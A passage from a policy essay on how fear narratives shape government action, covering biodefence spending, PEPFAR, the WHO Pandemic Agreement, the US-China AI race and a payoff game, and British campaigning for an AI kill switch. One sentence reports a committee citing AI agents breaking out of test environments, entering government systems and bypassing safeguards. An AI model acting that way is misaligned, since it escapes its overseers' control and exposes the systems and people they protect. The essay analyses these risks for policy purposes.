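Covid-19 doesn't fit the cycle well, because the panic brought emergency spending but little lasting preparation, even though more than a million Americans died. In 2021 Joe Biden proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress funded very little of it. Many authorizations in the 2006 act, which Congress had renewed in 2013 and 2019, lapsed in September 2023, less than five months after the official Covid emergency ended. The parties could not agree on whether to include measures on drug shortages in the renewal. A spending bill in December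 2024 included a compromise, but Republicans dropped the compromise after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill.

Many activities continued, because agencies can keep spending if Congress appropriates money without renewing an authorization. But Congress had voted almost unanimously after the anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, and no such agreement followed the deaths of a million Americans from Covid-19. The letters seemed to come from an enemy both parties opposed, whereas Covid-19 led to arguments over masks, vaccines and the powers of government. Further warnings about pandemics therefore reminded many Republicans of rules they had resented.

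### More laboratories, more handlers

Some of the new money paid for laboratories, which added to the danger they were meant to reduce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that registered laboratories at the second-highest containment level increased from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The United States had five laboratories at the highest level before 2001, and by 2007 it had 15 in operation, under construction or planned. No single agency was responsible for judging how many the country needed.

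Accidents followed. Texas A&M University paid a $1 million fine after failing to report promptly that a worker had caught brucellosis in 2006. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that, over more than a decade, an army site in Utah had sent nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax in samples that should have been dead. Neither incident caused an epidemic, and the laboratories also produced useful vaccines and tests, so the net effect on safety is hard to calculate.

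The anthrax letters are the most worrying evidence. Wampler's 2001 collection noted that the powder closely resembled anthrax from the old American weapons programme. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Investigators thought he may have wanted to revive interest in his vaccine. If they were right about Ivins, a trained biodefence researcher carried out the attack that justified training thousands more people to handle dangerous germs.

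Expanding secret defence research also makes it harder to reassure other countries. In July 2001, partly to protect defensive research and companies' secrets, the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. They were public health laboratories that received American funding. Inspectors with a standing right of access could have answered the charge more convincingly than officials in Washington did.

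### A work of mercy

In his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) and called it "a work of mercy". He asked for $15 billion over five years, mainly for Africa. He said that nearly 30 million Africans had the virus and only about 50,000 were receiving the drugs they needed. He noted that the price of treatment had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300, and set targets of treating two million people and preventing seven million infections.

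Bush's case for PEPFAR is hard to classify as either fear or hope. In the speech announcing PEPFAR, he described a terrible harm, but one that threatened other people. He spent much of the passage on AIDS describing the remedy and argued strongly that it would work. He also appealed to compassion and national pride. Some officials argued that AIDS could destabilise African states, but this was a minor theme of the speech.

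In May 2003 the House passed the PEPFAR bill by 375 votes to 41. In 2008 Congress approved up to $48 billion for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis, and it renewed the programme in 2013 and 2018 without a recorded vote. By 2024 PEPFAR had cost more than $110 billion and was supporting treatment for over 20 million people. The US government credits it with saving about 26 million lives. It had continued through three changes of party in the White House, with support from evangelical churches as well as Democrats.

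PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS abroad, lasted for practical reasons as well as compassion. Cheap drugs made its results easy to count, and it helped American diplomacy and bought American goods. Support weakened in 2023, when some Republicans claimed that its partners promoted abortion. Congress then renewed it for only one year, and that renewal expired in March 2025.

By 2025 the damage to PEPFAR was coming from the president rather than Congress. In January the Trump administration froze foreign aid. Kent (2026), in *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*, reports that Theopista Masenge, a paediatrician, was introducing new treatments for children with HIV at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, when she was told by phone to stop work. The administration then dismantled USAID, which ran much of PEPFAR. The programme still had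 defenders, and in July Senate Republicans removed a $400 million cut to it from a package of spending reductions. But Smart, in *State Department lays out a new global health arrangement in Rio*, reports that clinics were unsure of their funding even though Congress had already appropriated the money.

The administration is replacing the old model with five-year agreements under which governments pay for more of their own services and large international charities do less. Some African officials welcomed the greater control. But in July, *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026) reported that 120 awards for AIDS work by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would expire in September with no concrete replacement. Brookings' *The new 'America First Global Health Strategy' could erode years of progress* (2026) is similarly pessimistic.

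PEPFAR lasted 22 years before this upheaval. Its weakness was that most of the people who depended on it lived abroad and could not vote in US elections. Members of Congress could protect its budget but had no power to run its clinics.

### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, more than twenty heads of government called for a treaty on future pandemics. They compared the moment to the years after 1945, when leaders had built new institutions, so the appeal combined a warning with a positive vision. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2024. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The United States had left the talks in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO.

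WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but the text denies the organisation any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. Negotiators included that passage because opponents in several countries had campaigned against the treaty as a threat to national sovereignty. Memories of the pandemic had helped start the talks, but resentment of the measures taken against it limited what governments would accept.

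The governments postponed the hardest question, which is how to share pathogens and the products made from them. Under a proposed annex, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before sharing because they had to wait for Covid vaccines while rich countries bought more than they needed. The negotiators all know how bad a pandemic can be, but they disagree about who should pay.

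In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to negotiate the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival designs from African countries and the European Union, which differ over where samples and data should be kept and when a company's obligations begin. More than 80 countries had already proposed standard contracts, but negotiators have not settled whether to include these in the annex or have the WHO bargain with each company later.

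Campaigners have tried to restore the urgency. In June, the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) told leaders that the world must finish what it started. On 21 September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects had also warned against delay. But *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September session several delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. Poorer countries may be right to wait, because they lose their main bargaining power once they agree to share samples, though another outbreak could come before there is a deal.

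After another round of talks in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted the annex, so in December 2026, almost seven years after the first cases of Covid-19, the agreement has none of the 60 ratifications it needs to take effect.

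## How a threat narrative turns into a race

If the account of Yuri Ovchinnikov is right, he won money for Soviet biology by warning of what the Pentagon might build. American companies and officials have made a similar argument about Chinese AI since 2017. It leads from a technology's power to a reason for building it faster:

1. Advanced AI is decisive, so whoever has it first can dominate everyone else.
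2. A rival will build it if we don't.
3. No agreement to hold back would last.
4. Getting there first is therefore the safest course.

People who warn about AI's dangers often supply the first premise of the argument for racing to build it, because a claim that AI could destroy a country is also a claim about how powerful it will be.

### Whether advanced AI would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would have to improve in a sudden leap to provide a decisive military advantage, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual advance. It would also have to leave nuclear-armed states unable to threaten retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects something like this in "Situational Awareness". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A sudden leap is most plausible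 if AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement.

The opposing view is that AI resembles electricity, which spread through many economies without giving the first country to use it lasting control over the others. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. Some American officials have expressed similar views. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) "a distraction". David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

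"Race" can mean a sprint to a finish line or a contest for customers. Coming second in a contest for customers costs a country money but doesn't threaten its survival, so it gives leaders much less reason to take risks with safety.

### Whether China is racing

The case that the rivalry is real rests on how the Chinese state works. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes a system in which central and local governments, banks and companies all work towards the same goal once leaders call a technology strategic. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi Jinping called for national resources to speed up the use of AI across the economy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. Few people inside China could slow such a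 programme. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The publication Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize control of computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

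American limits on chip sales explain part of this difference. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. The H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, is in Nvidia's second tier. Bessent was defending his government's policy, but Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also thinks that a shortage of advanced chips and capital makes it unwise for Chinese companies to bet everything on ever larger models.

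Supporters can fairly claim that the controls have slowed China. Critics say that China isn't racing towards superintelligence, but they can't be sure it would hold back if it had more chips. There is strong evidence of broad economic and military competition, but only weak evidence of a Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence.

### Whether an agreement would hold

Arms control agreements are rare partly because inspectors may learn too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it weakens the state's defences. The Soviet Union broke a biological weapons treaty that had no inspectors. Ordinary AI is a bad candidate for such agreements because military and civilian systems look alike and both are spreading widely. Wang writes that "AI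 safety" in Beijing includes ideological control and the security of the regime, so the American and Chinese governments could sign the same sentence and mean different things.

Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could cover only projects to build superintelligence. These would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add checks. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would be harder if developers learned to train models across many sites or with far less computing power. Companies also train commercial models in the same giant data centres, so an inspector could count the chips and still not know whether a company was building a better coding assistant or attempting superintelligence.

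### Whether speed is the safest course

A country in the lead can write the rules and may have time to spend on safety. Bessent took this view in the spring of 2026, when he wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. If rivals won't stop, a country that stops alone gives up its influence and faces the danger anyway.

Rivals also hear the argument for speed. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, accepts that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, but thinks that race rhetoric makes the threat worse. If Chinese leaders believe American companies' claims that the loser will be permanently subjugated, they have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, to steal the technology or to disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited exports of two metals used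 in chipmaking and in 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. These are moves in a trade conflict and don't show that China is racing to superintelligence. The missile gap shows that a country can build hundreds of weapons in response to a lead its rival doesn't have.

Katzke and Futerman add a dilemma about secrecy. If spies can steal the results of an American crash programme, China keeps pace with little effort. If security is good enough to stop them, China may see an attack on the data centres as its only defence. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

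### A worked example with two countries

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how much the choice to race depends on the size of the danger and on trust. Two countries each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If either country races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both at −10 instead.

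A country that races alone therefore gets 5 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, an average of 5 − 15*p*. The table gives one country's average result for each combination.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −10*p* |
| **Race** | 5 − 15*p* | 1 − 11*p* |

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if 5 − 15*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be below 2/15, or about 13%. Below that level the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

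Above 13%, mutual restraint is stable, because a country that broke away would be worse off. But mutual racing is also stable, however frightened both countries are, because a country that stops alone still faces the same chance of disaster and gives up its share of the gains. Its average payoff falls from 1 − 11*p* to −10*p*.

A country's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. The table shows how confident it must be before holding back is the better choice.

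| Chance of disaster | Average from racing alone | Average if both race | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | −0.1 | No amount is enough |
| 15% | 2.75 | −0.65 | 77% |
| 20% | 2 | −1.2 | 44% |
| 30% | 0.5 | −2.3 | 22% |
| 50% | −2.5 | −4.5 | 8% |

A warning about disaster makes cooperation easier only if both governments believe it. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 5%, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will then do better by racing too.

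Talk about AI's power has the opposite effect. If leaders think that winning alone is worth 10 instead of 5, the level of danger at which they stop wanting to race alone rises from 13% to 35%. If they think that losing means domination, worth −5 instead of 0, then at a 20% chance of disaster they need to be 83% confident in their rival instead of 44%. A race narrative encourages both beliefs, and so can an extinction warning that dwells on the technology's future power.

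Among other simplifications, the game treats each country as one decision-maker, although companies do most of the work on AI, and assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race raised the chance of disaster from 20% to more than about 27%, a country would do better to stay out even while its rival raced. Loss framing may lead leaders to race anyway, since politicians who think they are losing tend to accept more risk than the average payoffs justify.

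### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman accept the race advocates' assumptions, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational and know it, and then ask what follows. They find three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival.
- **Loss of control.** Only a very sudden leap would give a decisive advantage, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
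- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Because of these dangers, they assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so inspections would not need to be close to perfect.

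Their numbers assume the conclusion that the worked example reaches only when the danger exceeds 13%. They write that even a mild preference for mutual restraint is enough. It is enough to make restraint stable, but a country with only a mild preference needs much more trust (77% in the table). They also describe a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with survival would then go ahead. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%.

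Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on leaders caring about humanity. They think that a government protecting only its own nation would still choose restraint if it understood the dangers and trusted the checks, whereas Nathan Sears thought that national framing usually defeats humanity framing. The weak point is their assumption that leaders do understand the dangers. They see political will as a bigger obstacle than inspection technology, but they don't explain how a campaigner could create it in two capitals at once.

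### How the race entered American policy

Most of this history comes from Transformer, whose writer co-wrote a paper critical of the race narrative. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups in the story.

American alarm began with China's 2017 AI plan. The same year, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

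In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, told Congress and the president that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, more officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

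Donald Trump kept the framing of AI as a race but changed the policies for winning it. His 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to win by spreading American technology abroad and removing regulation at home. By May 2026 his administration had eased controls on the H200 chip, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. On 16 November it tightened restrictions again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

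### Safety, containment and deregulation

Three groups have used the race narrative for different ends. Some people worried about catastrophe hoped that a secure American lead would leave time for safety. Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford, served on the 2021 commission and later helped prepare the chip controls. Officials who wanted to contain China supported the same controls as a way to weaken it. Companies and investors have used the narrative to argue against regulation, including California's SB 1047. OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and include looser copyright limits on training data.

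The narrative can even support opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict chip controls to keep China behind. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided", and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who is not his ally on this question, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

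Containment doesn't have to lead to racing. In the worked example, a country whose rival can't race has less to fear from holding back, so chip controls could give it time to be cautious. But an administration has to choose to use the time that way. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Safety advocates who supported the controls helped create a lead but couldn't control how the government used it.

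The narrative also makes cooperation harder to defend. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on AI regulation with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said its opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is one remark, but it is rare direct evidence of how American race language affects safety advocates in China.

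### The talks of 2026

Even so, the two governments began to talk. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) argues that by September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that officials held a first dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

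The Washington summit that month produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, though some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The White House announced that both countries would use Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

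In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same interview, he said that American companies must keep their lead and that competition would not affect the military agreement.

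These commitments have reached the second rung of the ladder, public statements, and the incident channel is a little further along. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) lists this problem among the open questions before the September meeting. The channel could also build some trust, but neither it nor an exchange of testing methods lets one government check whether the other is racing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

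### What Americans say about the race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an arms race on Americans several years before ChatGPT. They published the results in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report from a research group at Oxford. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

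- A security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI that serves all of humanity.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but did not reliably increase support for cooperation.

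In this experiment, a warning about the race weakened support for racing, but a warning combined with a hopeful appeal to common humanity did not. The messages came from different speakers, so people may have been responding to Musk rather than to his message. The official's article may also have added little, because everyone had already read that a race was under way. The results are also old, and most participants had never used a chatbot.

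Recent polls seem to conflict on whether Americans want to win the race, largely because their questions are worded differently. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public agrees the country must win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports two Change Research polls in which most voters chose stricter rules over staying ahead. The results in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) fall somewhere between these findings.

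| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more |
| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 voters | Stricter rules, even if US companies become less competitive? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
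| Pew, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% "extremely" or "very", 34% "somewhat" |

RAND's figure includes even people who answered just above the middle of the scale. Adding the people who told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important to those who felt more strongly gives 77%, close to RAND's result. Neither question included a trade-off. People can want their country to lead in AI and still refuse to give up safety rules for it, and the March 2025 poll by Change Research found majorities for both slowing China's AI development and stricter rules at home. But the trade-off in the Change Research polls was hypothetical, and voters might choose differently after a campaign in which one party blamed a Chinese breakthrough on regulation.

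Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. But in April 2026 more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, even when the question mentioned China taking the lead. Race narratives may therefore appeal more to officeholders than to the voters those officeholders cite, though none of these surveys asked officeholders.

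Many Americans also think their country is already behind. Pew found that 36% believed China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while a third weren't sure. Many voters will be ready to believe a politician who warns of losing the race, even though Bessent, who has access to American intelligence, puts China years behind in chips. None of the three reports gives results for a rule that China would also have to adopt.

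## Extinction warnings in Westminster and Washington, 2024 to 2026

Race narratives spread through companies and commissions that already had the attention of American officials. ControlAI, by contrast, knew nobody in the British Parliament when it began telling members that AI could kill everyone. Its campaign provides the fullest record of how officeholders respond to an extinction warning in person. Members of the US Congress heard the same warning all at once in September 2026, from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned to deliver it. Neither case was an experiment, and most of the evidence about the British one comes from campaigners or their allies.

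### A hundred and forty briefings

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings held for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, 126 attended by parliamentarians in person and 14 by staffers alone. Members of the Commons made up 42% of the total, members of the Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

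ControlAI asked the people it met to sign its campaign statement. When it first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything "with the word extinction in it". ControlAI kept the word, and by May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of whom sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. lgonza, the pseudonymous co-author of an assessment of the campaign, estimates that about 48.5% of the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed.

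The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took a bigger risk with their reputations. The number then grew steadily to about 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, and members found it easier to sign once they saw people they trusted on the list. This fits the suggestion that how effective legislators feel depends heavily on what other legislators are doing. Constituents also wrote to their MPs, although lgonza credits their emails alone with only five to ten signatures.

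García Martínez used to explain the danger at length in briefings and leave the practical steps until late. After one parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began mentioning those steps much earlier. A listener's party mattered less than expected, but members with a background in computer science, or an interest in problems that need coordination, such as the environment, responded differently from the rest.

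The campaign also got members to speak in public. In December 2025 MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. In January 2026 the Lords held two debates that covered the subject, one of them on an international moratorium. García Martínez also attributes members' interest to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

### How much the signatures prove

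The staffers were wrong, because dozens of politicians signed a text that mentions extinction. It is much less clear whether the word helped, because ControlAI used only one statement and no comparison group of parliamentarians saw a milder version. The people who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation, so there is no good reason to expect half of the remaining members to sign.

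An experiment would have been possible but not very sensitive. If ControlAI had used a version without the word in a random half of its 140 introductory meetings, there would have been 70 people in each group. With about half of them signing, the experiment could have reliably detected only a gap of around 23 percentage points or more, such as 49% against 72%. Members also talk to one another, so some people in each group would have heard about the other version.

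The wording makes the statement a gentler test than it first appears:

- **The warning is second-hand.** A signatory accepts that scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, without having to predict it personally.
- **The danger is also national.** A member who cares mainly about British security can agree with the statement.
- **The request is familiar.** A Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's policy, because the government had already promised the regulation.

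The 125 signatures therefore show that an extinction warning can be part of a successful appeal. They don't show that fear alone persuaded anyone.

lgonza calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, and compares it with eight others. The closest match is Zero Hour, which has won the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate and nature bill since 2020, or about 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 signatories in 16 months work out at about 94 a year. But 32 of them sat outside Westminster, and García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before lgonza starts counting. With both corrections, ControlAI's rate falls to about 56 a year. It also had about three people working on Parliament, while Zero Hour had one or two, so it recruited no faster for its staff.

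ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and a net zero target when Zero Hour began, whereas lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. The two people who wrote the assessment belong to a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclose all this, but they also chose which campaigns to compare.

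ControlAI mostly met people without executive power. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers. Still, its roughly 46 signatories in the Commons are far short of the 326 needed for a majority, and ministers decide which bills get debating time.

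### What became of the kill switch

The campaign's most concrete result was an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted it with ControlAI's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026 with support from Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. New clause 12, or NC12, would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text, under which a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

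1. Something had compromised the security or operation of important computer networks.
2. An AI system running in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it.
3. The result was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise for emergencies, and failure to comply would have been an offence. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown, and companies could have gone to the High Court. Ministers would also have had to publish a report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

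NC12 never mentions extinction. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". Sobel also gave an article supporting NC12 a title about British sovereignty. The campaign therefore recruited supporters partly by warning of a threat to humanity, but framed its proposed law in terms of national security. That framing suited a cyber security bill, but it limited the remedy to data centres in Britain.

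Sobel spoke when the Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, reminded the House that the United States had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so members were already thinking about British dependence on American technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three proposed changes and rejected them all. NC12 was not among them, and the bill passed its final Commons stage without it.

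The extinction warning is unlikely to explain this outcome. A much milder amendment, which would have sent data on AI incidents to the government's AI Security Institute, did not reach a vote either. Backbenchers can rarely change a bill at that stage unless ministers agree.

The idea persisted after the amendment failed. In a July debate, senior parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). In early September, peers called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, describes their case as based on protecting national security and notes the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

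The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it were still available elsewhere or if someone abroad developed another (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports a blunter form of the same doubt.

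This argument, about whether the remedy would work, has some force because the most advanced systems are mostly American. But it rebuts a claim that NC12 did not make. A switch could still stop an AI system that was attacking hospitals or power stations from a British data centre, and Sobel had told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market. It would not protect Britain from a superintelligence built in California, which is the danger ControlAI's briefings were about.

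On 19 October, ministers tabled their own amendment to the same bill to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that a government clause from that month would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If so, the clause would reach beyond the British data centres covered by NC12, but it would provide for inspection instead of shutdown.

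In November a Commons committee listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes a mainly hopeful argument, that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it. As evidence of damaged trust, it cites incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. MPs were still voting on the Lords' changes to the cyber bill on 24 November, when they rejected one amendment by 278 votes to 93 (Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026).

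Crediting ControlAI with the government's clause would probably overstate its influence. The campaign made the kill switch familiar and gave other parliamentarians a text to work from, but ministers acted after a summer of security incidents and chose a measure to address them. Signing rates and debates are not enough to separate the effect of the briefings from the effect of the news.

### Congress after Jacob Coxon's resignation

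Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10%.

Members of Congress responded within hours. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. They did not agree on what the action should be:

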